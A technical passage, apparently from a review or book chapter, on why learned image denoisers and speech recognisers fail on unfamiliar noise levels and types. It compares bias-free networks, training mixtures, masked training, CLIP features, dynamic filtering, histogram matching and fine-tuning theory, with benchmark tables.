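Mohan and colleagues compared DnCNN, a recurrent network, a multiscale UNet and a simplified DenseNet with bias-free versions of the same networks. They trained them on 400 photographs over several ranges of σ and tested them on 68 others. All four ordinary networks did well within their training range but badly outside it, where the bias-free versions continued to work. A bias-free network trained only on σ from 0 to 10 still denoised well at σ = 90.

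Huang and Dragotti (2021) give exact figures for a similar comparison in *WINNet*. They trained DnCNN and its bias-free version on noise with σ from 0 to 55 and tested both on 68 photographs. The table shows PSNR in decibels. The values for untreated images were calculated from σ.

| | σ = 5 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 85 | 125 | 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 34.2 | 20.2 | 15.1 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
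| DnCNN | 37.75 | 29.15 | 26.62 | 23.00 | 16.07 | 11.68 | 10.79 |
| Bias-free DnCNN | 37.73 | 29.11 | 26.58 | 25.12 | 24.10 | 22.70 | 22.18 |

Removing the biases lowers performance on these images by at most 0.04 dB within the training range and raises it by 8 dB at σ = 85. The loss is somewhat larger, between 0.10 and 0.16 dB, when each network trains and tests at one fixed noise level. Huang and Dragotti take this as a sign that a bias-free network can represent fewer functions.

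Newer designs also have this property. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, trained a colour denoiser with only 0.82 million weights on σ up to about 64. On 100 patches of photographs, it reached 28.9 dB at σ = 65 and 22.8 dB at σ = 150. At σ = 200, more than three times the highest training level, it improved the noisy input by 12.6 dB, from 7.4 dB to 20.0 dB.

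These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because Markou clipped all pixel values to the normal range before denoising, which already removes part of the noise. Without this step, an image with σ = 200 would score about 2 dB rather than 7.4 dB. In a separate test at σ = 50, turning the clipping off lowered the network's score by 2.23 dB, though some of that loss may be due to mismatch, since the network had trained on clipped images. Markou tested one trained network and no version with biases, so the evidence that biases cause the collapse still comes from the earlier comparisons. In a further check, a single layer normalization, which divides the values by their own spread, was enough to destroy the scaling property.

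### What scaling explains

The scaling property cannot be the whole explanation, because the single gain g also has it (doubling y doubles gy) but performs poorly at a new noise level. Multiplying a noisy image by a constant scales the signal and the noise equally, so the SNR stays the same, whereas raising the noise in a given photograph from σ = 10 to σ = 50 lowers the SNR by 14 dB.

Scaling turns an unfamiliar noise level into an unfamiliar contrast. For a bias-free network, a photograph at σ = 50 is equivalent to the same photograph with a fifth of the contrast at σ = 10. The network can handle it if the training images contained enough low-contrast material.

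Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, measured how often this is the case. They studied denoisers with a slightly stronger property, in which adding a constant brightness to the input also adds it to the output. They gave each noisy patch a difficulty Δ, the distance between its noisy and clean versions after division by the standard deviation of the noisy one. For a patch of d pixel values,

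Δ² ≈ d / (1 + SNR)

Photographs contain both smooth sky and rough texture, so patches have a wide range of SNRs even at a single noise level σ. At a given Δ, the denoiser's error on the rescaled patch hardly depended on σ. Saied and Fleuret then counted how many patches at each test noise level fell within the central 95% of the difficulties seen in training.

| Trained at | Tested at σ = 10 | σ = 30 | σ = 50 |
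|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 10 | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| σ = 30 | 34% | 95% | 96% |
| σ = 50 | 19% | 68% | 95% |

Training on weak noise covers most of the difficulties of strong noise, because smooth patches have a low SNR even in weak noise, but training on strong noise covers few of the difficulties of weak noise. Saied and Fleuret's PSNR results show the same asymmetry: denoisers worked better when the noise rose than when it fell. Mohan and colleagues trained their networks on ranges that began at zero, so they tested only the easier direction.

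A bias-free network also changes its matrix A_y with the SNR, which a single gain cannot do. Each row of this matrix contains the weights for computing one output pixel from the noisy ones. Mohan and colleagues examined the rows and found that as the noise increased, the network averaged over larger areas but still avoided averaging across edges. In effect, it kept a limited number of image features, and this number fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ. The noise power that passes through is σ² times the number of features, so the error grows in proportion to σ rather than σ².

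By this rule, a fivefold increase in σ should lower the PSNR by 7 dB, whereas a fixed filter would let through 14 dB more noise. The bias-free DnCNN in the table above loses 8.6 dB between σ = 5 and 25 and 6.4 dB between σ = 25 and 125, so the rule is roughly right. The rule describes how the networks behave but doesn't explain why training on weak noise makes them behave this way. Mohan and colleagues conclude only that bias prevents generalization and that removing bias allows it.

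Biases do no harm, however, if the input always arrives at the same scale. Saied and Fleuret left them in place and put a wrapper around the network instead. The wrapper subtracts the mean m of the noisy image, divides by its standard deviation r, runs the network h, and then reverses both steps:

f(y) = r · h((y − m) / r) + m

This made DnCNN about as robust as building the property into every layer did. It also worked for SwinIR and Restormer, two transformer networks that otherwise performed poorly at noise levels other than the one they were trained on. Removing the biases would not give these networks the scaling property, because their attention and layer normalization steps also break it.

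At the noise level used in training, the wrapper lowered DnCNN's score by at most 0.15 dB, and at σ = 50 the wrapped version was slightly better. Differences this small may not come from the wrapper, because the plain and wrapped versions were trained with different loss functions. The wrapper added no measurable running time on a graphics processor. On real smartphone photographs, SwinIR scored 39.27 dB without the wrapper and 39.26 dB with it.

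The wrapper uses one standard deviation for the whole image, so it cannot correct for noise that is stronger in some areas than in others. *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance* (2025) addresses this with layers that preserve scaling inside the network, and reports better results on unfamiliar noise, especially at high levels. Scaling does not guarantee good results on a new type of noise, and it does not correct for blur. In preliminary tests on blurred and noisy images, the bias-free networks of Mohan and colleagues handled new noise levels but did no better than ordinary networks at new levels of blur.

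### Training over a range of levels

The most common precaution is to include every expected noise level in the training data. Gnansambandam and Chan (2020), in *One Size Fits All*, worked out the effect on the single gain. Training over several levels gives

g = s² / (s² + v̄)

where v̄ is the average noise variance in the training data. If half of the examples have v = 0.25 and half have v = 1, the gain is 0.615. The error is then 0.243 at the lower level and 0.527 at the higher one, where the best possible values are 0.20 and 0.50. Both are much better than the 0.3125 and 0.68 of the mismatched gains. But the compromise costs 21% at the lower level and only 5% at the higher one, because the noisier examples dominate the average.

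Gnansambandam and Chan found a similar pattern in DnCNN. They divided the range from σ = 0 to 100 into ten bands and trained a specialist network for each band as its reference. They then trained a single network for all ten bands with three mixtures of training data.

| PSNR at | Specialists | Equal shares | Loss limited to about 0.4 dB | Losses evened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0–10 | 38.04 | 37.24 | 37.64 | 37.86 |
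| σ = 10–20 | 31.73 | 31.41 | 31.46 | 31.54 |
| σ = 40–50 | 26.66 | 26.58 | 26.56 | 26.53 |
| σ = 90–100 | 23.84 | 23.84 | 23.80 | 23.70 |
| Share of training data at σ = 0–10 | – | 10% | 32.7% | 81.3% |

With equal shares, the general network matched the specialist in the strongest noise but fell 0.8 dB short of it in the weakest. This is probably because training minimised the squared error, which is about 26 times as large in the noisiest band as in the cleanest. A small relative improvement on very noisy images therefore lowers the total error more than a large relative improvement on nearly clean ones.

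To find better shares, Gnansambandam and Chan trained the network for a few passes, measured how far it fell short of the specialist in each band, and moved training examples to the bands with the largest shortfalls. They repeated this 25 times. Evening out the shortfalls required giving 81.3% of the data to the cleanest band and lowered performance in the noisiest by up to 0.14 dB. Equal shares may be better for some uses, such as photographs taken in the dark.

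The method takes a lot of computation because it requires a set of specialists. As a shortcut for σ from 0 to 50, Gnanasambandam and Chan suggest putting about 70% of the examples in the range 0 to 10 and progressively fewer above it. This gave fairly even losses with three different networks. *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal* (2023) extends the same goal to Gaussian, Poisson and speckle noise together.

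Changing the proportion of training data at each noise level does not help at levels beyond the training range. The DnCNN that Huang and Dragotti trained on σ from 0 to 55 was already 2 dB behind its bias-free version at σ = 65. The SwinIR that Saied and Fleuret trained on the same range was more robust than a version trained at one level, but its performance still varied more than that of the wrapped network.

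### Supplying a noise-level estimate

If the single-gain denoiser were given the noise variance v, it could compute the best gain for every input. Even a rough estimate would help. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. The gain is then 0.667 and the excess error is 0.056, less than a third of the 0.18 produced by the gain for v = 0.25.

Huang and Dragotti describe two image denoisers built on this idea. FFDNet takes a noise-level map along with the image, so it can also handle noise that varies across the image, but the user has to supply the map. CBDNet has a second network that estimates the map from the noisy image.

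A noise-level estimate is useful outside the training range only if both the estimator and the denoiser still work there. BUIFD, another denoiser in Huang and Dragotti's comparison, estimates the noise level with an ordinary convolutional network and blends the noisy image with a learned expectation of clean images according to the SNR. After training on σ from 0 to 55, it scored 18.81 dB at σ = 85, better than DnCNN (16.07 dB) but far below the bias-free version (24.10 dB). Within the training range, it was up to 1 dB worse than DnCNN.

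Huang and Dragotti's network, WINNet, relies less on learned behaviour for this step. It splits the image into coarse and detailed parts, then removes noise from the details by soft thresholding. The thresholds change in proportion to the estimated noise level, so they double if the noise is twice as strong as in training. This scaling would supply the correction missing from the earlier example with t = 30.

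WINNet estimates the noise level by cutting the image into small patches, giving most weight to the smooth ones, and finding the direction in which the patches vary least. Smooth image content varies in only a few directions, whereas white noise varies equally in all of them, so the variation in that direction is mostly noise. The estimates remained accurate up to σ = 100, although the training data stopped at 55. The method assumes white noise, so correlated noise would make the estimates less accurate.

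WINNet has roughly a quarter as many weights as the bias-free DnCNN but scored about the same, with 24.23 dB at σ = 85 and 22.23 dB at σ = 145. When trained only at σ = 25, it did better than the bias-free network in stronger noise and at σ = 5, but worse at σ = 15.

### The price in speech recognition

A speech recogniser outputs words, so its output cannot scale with the loudness of its input. Developers usually rely on training it at a range of noise levels instead. *ASR Under Noise*, a study of Javanese and Sundanese speech recognition, shows that this training can have drawbacks.

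Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on about 60 hours of read speech in each language. They trained one version of each model on the clean recordings and another on recordings mixed with sounds such as sirens, traffic and babble, at SNRs from −20 to 20 dB. The test noise came from eight other classes of sound, including pink noise and indoor public spaces, so the type of noise was new as well. The table gives the WER of the smallest and largest models.

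| Model and language | Training | Clean | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, Javanese | Clean | 60.43% | 72.20% | 84.04% | 101.47% | 128.82% |
| | Noisy | 65.09% | 73.16% | 80.02% | 90.94% | 100.52% |
| Tiny, Sundanese | Clean | 40.37% | 51.23% | 70.98% | 133.43% | 280.62% |
| | Noisy | 43.82% | 53.18% | 62.44% | 84.40% | 121.24% |
| Large-v3, Javanese | Clean | 21.14% | 25.48% | 30.40% | 41.02% | 62.93% |
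| | Noisy | 22.50% | 25.16% | 28.37% | 35.18% | 48.41% |
| Large-v3, Sundanese | Clean | 3.72% | 4.94% | 7.08% | 12.80% | 32.81% |
| | Noisy | 4.10% | 5.07% | 6.16% | 9.30% | 17.15% |

At 0 dB, noisy training lowered Tiny's WER by 10.5 percentage points in Javanese and 49 points in Sundanese. On clean speech, it raised the WER by 4.7 and 3.5 points, respectively. Noise-trained Tiny becomes the better choice once the signal-to-noise ratio falls to somewhere between 10 and 5 dB. Its large gain at 0 dB has little practical value, because a transcript with a WER above 80% is useless. The improvement for Large-v3 in Sundanese, where the WER fell from 12.80% to 9.30%, matters more.

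WER on clean speech rose for all four sizes of Whisper in both languages. The relative increase was between 6% and 10% for both Tiny and Large-v3. In percentage points, the increase was smaller for Large-v3, but given the similar relative increases, this is weak evidence that a larger network can learn noisy speech without giving up much else.

The study also tested SpecAugment, which hides random time stretches and frequency bands in the clean training speech and adds no noise. It changed Tiny's WER on clean speech by less than 0.6 points. At 0 dB, it lowered Tiny's WER from 133.43% to 104.14% in Sundanese but raised it from 101.47% to 106.40% in Javanese. It lowered Large-v3's WER at 0 dB in both languages, though by less than noisy training did.

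## Why networks fail on unfamiliar kinds of noise

Removing the biases from a denoiser helps with noise of a new strength, but a new kind of noise can greatly reduce its performance even at the training strength. *IDF* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2025) tested several denoisers trained only on Gaussian noise with σ = 15. One test used spatially correlated noise, made by averaging Gaussian noise over 3 × 3 pixels. This noise was as strong as the training noise, so an image with either scores about 24.6 dB before denoising. On 68 photographs, DnCNN scored 33.64 dB on the training noise and 28.19 dB on the correlated noise. SwinIR fell from 34.00 to 27.27 dB, and Restormer from 33.99 to 24.14 dB, slightly worse than without denoising.

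Part of this loss would occur in any network, because correlated noise is harder to average away. Averaging each 3 × 3 block in a flat area reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 15 to 5, but that of the correlated noise only to 10.6. This difficulty can't explain Restormer's score, though, because the unprocessed noisy images would have scored higher. Two other denoisers trained on the same Gaussian noise scored over 29 dB.

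### Learning the noise instead of the image

Chen and colleagues think denoisers fail on unfamiliar noise because they overfit to the noise in their training images. A denoiser can lower its training loss by learning what images look like and reconstructing them, or by learning to detect the training noise and subtract it. If every training image contains the same noise, they argue, detecting the noise is easier, so the network learns to do that and fails when the noise changes.

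To test the idea, they trained a SwinIR on microscope images of stained tissue, then applied it to ordinary photographs, using Gaussian noise both times. If the network had relied on knowledge of its training images, it should have done badly on the photographs, but it removed the noise and preserved the scene. The evidence is a single example picture without scores, and the test did not include other types of noise. The failures on other noise come from a different SwinIR, trained on natural images.

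The tissue test shows that a denoiser can work without much knowledge of natural scenes, but the denoiser may still have learned more than the noise. Tissue images and photographs both have smooth areas bounded by edges. Mohan and colleagues observed that their denoisers average within such areas and avoid averaging across edges, a method that could clean both kinds of image.

The two kinds of learning are also hard to separate in principle. The estimate with the lowest mean squared error is the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy image y, weighted by their probability. Because x + n = y, this average satisfies

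E[x | y] = y − E[n | y]

Estimating the image also means estimating the noise, so the result depends on the statistics of both. Even a network that modelled images perfectly would make mistakes on a new type of noise. Suppose a pixel is 100 grey levels brighter than its smooth surroundings. Gaussian noise with σ = 15 produces an error that large less than once in ten billion pixels, so the bright dot is almost certainly part of the scene, and the denoiser should keep it. In an image with salt-and-pepper noise, the same dot is probably an error, but a network trained only on that Gaussian noise has not learned to remove it.

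### Masked training

Chen and colleagues address this problem by hiding most of the image during training, so that the network can no longer succeed just by detecting the noise. They use a transformer similar to SwinIR. Its first layer converts each pixel's three colour values into a longer list of features without mixing neighbouring pixels. The input mask then replaces the features of randomly chosen pixels with zeros. The best versions mask between 75% and 90% of the pixels. The network must reconstruct the complete clean image from the rest.

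The input mask also creates a mismatch between training and use. The network trains only on images with some pixels hidden, and when it receives a complete image in use, its output is too bright. Chen and colleagues therefore add an attention mask, which hides about 75% of the features in each self-attention layer, where the network relates the pixels in a small window to one another. This makes processing a complete image more like processing a masked one.

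On a mild mixture of noises, the network's PSNR was 27.81 dB without masks, 26.96 dB with the input mask alone, 29.17 dB with the attention mask alone and 29.74 dB with both. Chen and colleagues call the input mask the crucial factor because the network with only that mask still removed most of the noise, although it got the brightness wrong. However, the attention mask alone gave more than two thirds of the PSNR gain achieved with both masks.

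The next table shows their results on 24 photographs for the same network with and without both masks. All training used Gaussian noise with σ = 15.

| Test noise | Weakest level: no masks | Masks | Strongest level: no masks | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle | 29.84 dB | 31.22 dB | 24.44 dB | 29.10 dB |
| Poisson | 27.70 dB | 30.59 dB | 19.45 dB | 25.46 dB |
| Salt-and-pepper | 25.36 dB | 30.52 dB | 16.46 dB | 22.48 dB |
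| Correlated | 29.34 dB | 29.55 dB | 25.46 dB | 27.27 dB |
| Mixture | 28.12 dB | 30.31 dB | 21.44 dB | 26.91 dB |

Masking helped in every case, and more so in strong noise. The gain was only 0.2 dB for the weakest correlated noise, which is about as strong as the training noise. Some of the larger gains may therefore reflect better handling of new noise levels rather than new noise types. For salt-and-pepper noise, however, the gain was 5 dB even at the weakest level. This may be because filling in a hidden pixel from its neighbours is almost the same task as replacing a black or white one.

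Masking also makes the network lose detail on the noise it was trained on. In Kim and colleagues' tests at σ = 15, the masked network scored 30.78 dB on the 68 photographs, 3.2 dB less than SwinIR. On 100 urban scenes, which have a lot of fine regular structure, it scored 5.2 dB less.

The masked network's advantage over other networks also depends on how those networks were trained. In strong speckle noise, Chen and colleagues' DnCNN scored 25.22 dB, almost 4 dB less than their masked network. Cheng, Liang and Tan (2024), in *Transfer CLIP for Generalizable Image Denoising*, repeated the comparison on the same 24 photographs with another DnCNN trained at σ = 15, which scored 29.53 dB against the masked network's 28.76 dB. Two networks with the same design and training noise can evidently differ by 4 dB on unfamiliar noise, so a comparison with a single baseline is weak evidence.

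### Frozen features from CLIP

Cheng and colleagues take image features from CLIP, an OpenAI model that was trained to match images with their captions, not to remove noise. They passed clean and noisy versions of a picture through one of CLIP's image encoders, a ResNet-50, and compared the features at five scales. At the first four scales, the two versions gave similar features, while pictures of different subjects gave clearly different ones. Neither a ResNet-50 trained to classify images nor Restormer had this robustness.

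Their denoiser keeps the CLIP encoder's weights fixed during training. A second network, the decoder, starts from the coarsest of the four sets of features and adds the finer ones step by step as it enlarges the image. At the last step it also receives the noisy image, because the features lack fine detail. Without the noisy image, the score at σ = 15 fell from 34.69 to 30.37 dB. During training, the method multiplies the features by random values close to one to keep the decoder from relying too closely on their exact values. This raised the score at σ = 50 from 26.87 to 27.39 dB.

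Cheng and colleagues also trained the same architecture without freezing the encoder. The scores are for 24 photographs, without the random multiplication.

| Encoder | Gaussian, σ = 15 (training noise) | Gaussian, σ = 50 | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen | 34.69 dB | 26.87 dB | 30.60 dB |
| CLIP, trained further | 34.91 dB | 19.03 dB | 27.37 dB |
| Trained from random weights | 34.89 dB | 20.87 dB | 29.61 dB |

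This is better evidence of overfitting than the tissue test, because the architecture and the training noise are the same in all three rows. Letting the encoder adapt to the training noise improved performance by 0.2 dB on that noise but reduced it by between 1 and 8 dB on the others. The reduction was much larger for a new noise level than for speckle.

The reason the CLIP features are robust is less clear. Cheng and colleagues suggest that captions don't describe fine texture, so training on them did little to make CLIP represent it, or the noise that resembles it. But they got some of the same benefit from MoCo-v3, an encoder trained on images without captions. It scored 25.59 dB at σ = 50 and did slightly better than CLIP on salt-and-pepper noise. Alternatively, the noise may not have been new to CLIP. Kim and colleagues point out that CLIP's enormous training set already contained many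 types of noise, and they list its results only for reference.

### Iterative dynamic filtering

Kim and colleagues restrict what their network can output. Their denoiser replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and eight neighbours, and the network only chooses the weights, separately for each pixel. The process repeats up to ten times. In odd-numbered rounds the neighbours are two pixels away, which widens the area that contributes to the average.

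The network computes nine raw values w₁ to w₉ for each pixel and converts them into weights:

aᵢ = |wᵢ|³ / Σₖ |wₖ|³

The weights are never negative and add up to one (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so the new pixel must lie between the darkest and brightest of the nine. Whatever the noise, the network can't shift the brightness of a flat area or insert a texture it memorized in training. Without this normalization, its score on a strong mixture of noises fell from 27.52 to 23.02 dB.

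The network computes the weights from three kinds of information. The first is a set of simple image features, calculated after dividing the image by its overall magnitude so that they depend less on the noise level. The second is the correlation between each pixel and its neighbours, which helps to tell flat areas from edges. The third is the mean and spread of what the network removed in the previous round. An optional stopping rule ends the process when the central pixel's weight hardly changes between rounds, which reduces the number of rounds by about 30% with a small loss of quality in most tests.

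The network has only 0.04 million weights, so it might generalize better simply because it is small. To test this, Kim and colleagues shrank DnCNN and Restormer to the same size. On urban scenes at σ = 50, the smaller versions scored 19.74 and 20.11 dB, against 25.06 dB for dynamic filtering. Kim and colleagues conclude that shrinking a network does little to prevent overfitting. It seems to help somewhat, since the full-size DnCNN scored only 16.08 dB, though the two versions of DnCNN may also have differed in how they were trained.

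Training on a wider range of noise levels did not solve the problem of new noise types. When Kim and colleagues trained on σ from 15 to 50 instead of 15 alone, the masked network's score on correlated noise fell from 26.72 to 25.07 dB. On real smartphone photographs, the score of CGNet, a network with 119 million weights, fell from 27.32 to 25.36 dB. Dynamic filtering improved slightly in both tests.

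### The three methods on the same images

Kim and colleagues tested all three methods on the same 68 photographs. The figures are PSNR in decibels. Apart from CLIP's original training, the only noise used in training was Gaussian with σ = 15.

| Test noise | DnCNN | SwinIR | Restormer | Masked training | CLIP features | Dynamic filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 15 | 33.64 | 34.00 | 33.99 | 30.78 | 33.61 | 32.18 |
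| Gaussian, σ = 50 | 15.87 | 16.07 | 20.15 | 20.95 | 25.84 | 25.73 |
| Correlated, as strong as in training | 28.19 | 27.27 | 24.14 | 28.13 | 29.34 | 29.20 |
| Strong Poisson | 19.36 | 19.45 | 22.23 | 24.17 | 27.63 | 27.47 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 2% of pixels | 24.02 | 23.23 | 23.60 | 29.74 | 29.82 | 33.38 |
| Strong speckle | 24.55 | 24.08 | 25.16 | 27.94 | 29.50 | 29.18 |
| Strong mixture | 21.38 | 21.26 | 23.49 | 25.60 | 28.36 | 28.11 |

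CLIP features and dynamic filtering perform almost equally well on unfamiliar noise, except for salt-and-pepper, where dynamic filtering is 3.6 dB better. On the training noise, CLIP features lose about 0.4 dB compared with SwinIR, while dynamic filtering loses 1.8 dB. Masked training loses the most on the training noise and performs worse than both on every unfamiliar noise.

DnCNN and SwinIR did worst on Gaussian noise with σ = 50, a type of noise they had been trained on but at a new level. The tests with strong Poisson or mixed noise therefore also measure robustness to noise level. The table also doesn't include a reference network trained on each test noise, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining loss is avoidable.

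### Histogram matching

In *Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching*, Fu, Zhang and Yang (2025) handle unknown noise without changing the denoiser. Their method converts the noise to approximately Gaussian noise with σ = 15, then applies a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise at that level.

The obvious difficulty is that converting the noise requires an estimate of it, and anyone who had an accurate estimate could simply subtract it. Fu and colleagues start with a rough estimate and improve it in three rounds:

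1. Smooth the image so heavily that almost no noise remains, then subtract the smoothed image from the noisy one. The difference contains the noise and some fine texture.
2. Replace each value in the difference with the Gaussian value of the same rank.
3. Add the new values to the smoothed image and run the denoiser.
4. Rescale the recovered texture, which step 2 distorted along with the noise, and remove leftover noise with a second denoiser.
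5. Use the result in place of the smoothed image and return to the subtraction.

If F₁(n) is the share of values in the difference that are no greater than n, and F₀ is the same function for the Gaussian target, step 2 is

n′ = F₀⁻¹(F₁(n))

Suppose salt-and-pepper noise has turned 10% of the pixels white. These pixels make up roughly the top tenth of the differences, with values that might be around 150. The top tenth of a Gaussian distribution with σ = 15 starts at 19 and rarely goes above 60, so the white pixels become ordinary Gaussian errors.

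Fu and colleagues tested the method with several denoisers. The table gives PSNR for two of them, both trained at σ = 15. The results for artificial noise come from 24 photographs.

| Test noise | DnCNN | DnCNN with matching | CLIP features | CLIP features with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 25 | 24.58 | 32.12 | 31.77 | 32.05 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels | 12.77 | 31.85 | 22.57 | 32.53 |
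| Poisson | 20.23 | 30.19 | 29.61 | 30.08 |
| Speckle | 23.56 | 31.51 | 30.64 | 31.40 |
| Circular repeating pattern | 21.70 | 31.62 | 26.92 | 30.99 |
| Real smartphone photographs | 29.06 | 35.59 | 30.21 | 35.20 |

For comparison, a DnCNN trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 25 scored 32.24 dB, so matching closed almost the whole gap for that noise. Much of the very large gain on salt-and-pepper noise probably comes from the initial smoothing, which includes a median filter. This filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and is a standard way to remove isolated black and white pixels.

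The noise levels differ from those in Kim and colleagues' table, but both groups used the same set of smartphone photographs. On these photographs, masked training scored 28.65 dB, CLIP features 30.19 dB and dynamic filtering 32.08 dB, all well below the 35.59 dB of DnCNN with matching. A noise converter trained on real camera noise reached 39.24 dB in Fu and colleagues' comparison, so training on the target noise still adds several decibels. Training on simulated camera noise also helps. Cheng and colleagues' CLIP denoiser scored 34.79 dB on the same photographs when they trained it this way.

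Histogram matching is limited in practice because the user must know what class of noise is present. Rank matching changes how often each value occurs but not where, so correlated noise stays correlated. For such noise, Fu and colleagues also match the frequency components and rearrange the pixels to separate neighbours. For noise that depends on image brightness, they match small blocks separately. Results also depend on the denoiser, because the converted noise is only approximately Gaussian. Restormer with matching did worse than the simpler FFDNet on salt-and-pepper noise and on real photographs, which Fu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to exact Gaussian noise.

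### Why babble is hard

A speech enhancer can often recognise speech by features that the noise of a fan or a passing car lacks. Voiced sounds have energy at multiples of the speaker's pitch, and loudness rises and falls with the syllables. If none of the training noise has these features, the network can lower its loss by keeping everything that resembles a voice. A network that does this also keeps the background voices in babble noise.

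The extreme case is a single competing speaker. Let a and b be two equally loud voices with the same statistical properties, and let y = a + b. Without further information, exchanging the two voices gives an equally probable explanation of the recording, so E[a | y] = E[b | y]. The two estimates must add up to y, which means that

E[a | y] = E[b | y] = y / 2

The estimate of the wanted voice with the lowest mean squared error is the mixture at half volume, which is the useless output in Le Roux and colleagues' example. More training can't improve on it. The network needs something that distinguishes the speakers, such as a difference in loudness, a sample of the wanted voice, or a second microphone that shows where each voice comes from.

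Background speech becomes steadier as more people talk. If N voices are equally loud and rise and fall independently, the relative fluctuation of their combined power shrinks roughly as 1/√N. It is half as large with four voices as with one, and a tenth as large with a hundred. The babble of a big crowd is therefore close to steady noise with the spectrum of speech, while a conversation at the next table is closer to a single competing speaker. A network trained on one may do badly on the other, even though a noise database might label both as babble.

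The remedies for images are unlikely to help much with background speech. Masked training teaches a network to reconstruct plausible content, but a background speaker's words are also plausible speech. Matching the distribution of sample values would leave the speaker's pitch and rhythm largely intact. Training on babble can teach a network to keep the louder or nearer voice, but when the voices are equally prominent, a reference network trained on the same babble would fail too. A speech recogniser has the same problem because it may correctly transcribe the wrong speaker.

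## Fine-tuning on a few clean and noisy pairs

Fine-tuning continues training from the already trained weights on a few clean and noisy pairs from the target domain, so the network learns the new noise directly. The pairs might come from four photographs taken with a new camera or 40 seconds of speech mixed with siren noise. With so little data, the main decisions are which weights to change and how much they can change.

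### Overfitting and forgetting

Retraining every weight on only a few pairs can lead to overfitting. A network with millions of weights can lower its error on those pairs by learning details of their particular voices or scenes, and then do worse on other recordings from the same place.

Forgetting is a separate problem that occurs even with unlimited target data. When the single-gain denoiser from earlier is trained at a noise variance of 0.25 and then fine-tuned at a variance of 1, its gain falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Its error at the original variance rises from 0.20 to 0.3125 because the fine-tuning data contain no examples at that noise level.

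The usual precaution is to freeze most layers and retrain only the last one or two. This leaves far fewer weights to fit to the new pairs, but it limits adaptation to the features that the frozen layers compute. If those features are the same for a siren as for a sung vowel, the retrained layers cannot separate the two sounds. Other options are to train small matrices added to the frozen layers (low-rank adapters), to retrain a fixed subset of the existing weights, or to retrain all the weights with a low learning rate and a penalty for moving far from their original values.

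### Layer variational analysis

In *Interpretations of Domain Adaptations via Layer Variational Analysis*, Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2023) offer a theory of when fine-tuning works and a formula that replaces gradual training of the last layer with a single calculation.

The theory starts from a measure of how different the two domains are. For each target pair, consisting of a noisy input x̃ and its clean label ỹ, find the nearest source pair (x, y). The data deviation is the largest of these distances:

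ε_data = maxᵢ minⱼ ‖(x̃ᵢ, ỹᵢ) − (xⱼ, yⱼ)‖

One unusual target recording is enough to make the deviation large. A new sentence in familiar noise is also enough, because the distance depends on the speech as well as the noise.

The theorem concerns a network g that keeps the early layers of the old network f and changes the later ones by a function δF. If ε_pre² limits the old network's squared error on the source data, the new network's mean squared error on the target data satisfies

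L(g) ≤ C₁ ε_pre² + C₂ ε_data²

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the target inputs and on how strongly the layers can amplify a difference between two inputs. Both constants can be very large in a deep network. The proof splits the target error into the old network's error on the nearest source pair, the difference between the two labels, the change in output when x becomes x̃, and the effect of δF, then bounds each part separately.

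The bound shows that a well-trained network has a limited error on similar data, but not that fine-tuning reduces this error. It requires only that δF be small enough compared with the data deviation, so it holds even for the old network with no update (δF = 0) and for small updates that make the network worse. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless present it as a guarantee that transfer succeeds when the domains are similar.

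The second part of the analysis is more practical. Let z and z̃ be the features that the frozen layers compute from x and x̃, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the last layer. Tseng and colleagues define the transferal residue as

qᵢ = (ỹᵢ − yᵢ) − J(z̃ᵢ − zᵢ) + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first term is the change in the label between the paired examples. The second subtracts the part of this change that the old network already produces in response to the new input, and the third adds the old network's error on the source example. The best update to the last layer is the one whose output is closest to q, so Tseng and colleagues interpret q as the amount of new knowledge to learn.

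For an affine last layer, which only multiplies by weights W and adds constants, the expression becomes much simpler. J is then equal to W, and W(z̃ᵢ − zᵢ) is exactly f(x̃ᵢ) − f(xᵢ). Substituting this gives

qᵢ = ỹᵢ − yᵢ − f(x̃ᵢ) + f(xᵢ) + yᵢ − f(xᵢ) = ỹᵢ − f(x̃ᵢ)

Everything from the source domain cancels, leaving only the old network's error on the target pair, whichever source example that pair was matched with. This would explain why Tseng and colleagues got similar speech scores with and without optimal transport, which matches examples across two data sets so that the total distance between them is smallest.

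With the target features as the rows of a matrix Z and the residues as the rows of Q, the best change to the weights is

δW = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀQ

This is ordinary least squares. Suppose there is one feature, with values 1 and 2 in two target examples, and the residues are 0.5 and 1.1. The update is then

δW = (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.1) / (1² + 2²) = 2.7 / 5 = 0.54

It leaves errors of −0.04 and 0.02, and the sum of squared errors falls from 1.46 to 0.002. If the layer could also learn a constant, a weight change of 0.6 and a constant of −0.1 would fit both examples perfectly. With only two examples, we can't tell whether that constant is real or the layer has overfit their noise.

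The old output weight also cancels out. If it was 1, the target labels must have been 1.5 and 3.1, and the new weight is 1.54. If it had been 3, the same labels would have given an update of −1.46 and again a new weight of 1.54. Whenever the target examples determine all the weights, the formula refits the last layer from the target data alone, and only the frozen layers retain anything learned from the source domain. With too few examples, ZᵀZ has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse that Tseng and colleagues use then gives the smallest of the best-fitting changes, so the new weights still depend on the old ones.

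Gradient descent and the closed-form update minimise the same squared error on the same layer. Because the layer is linear, gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum and would reach an equally good fit after enough steps, so the closed-form update can only be faster.

### Speech in siren noise and blurred images

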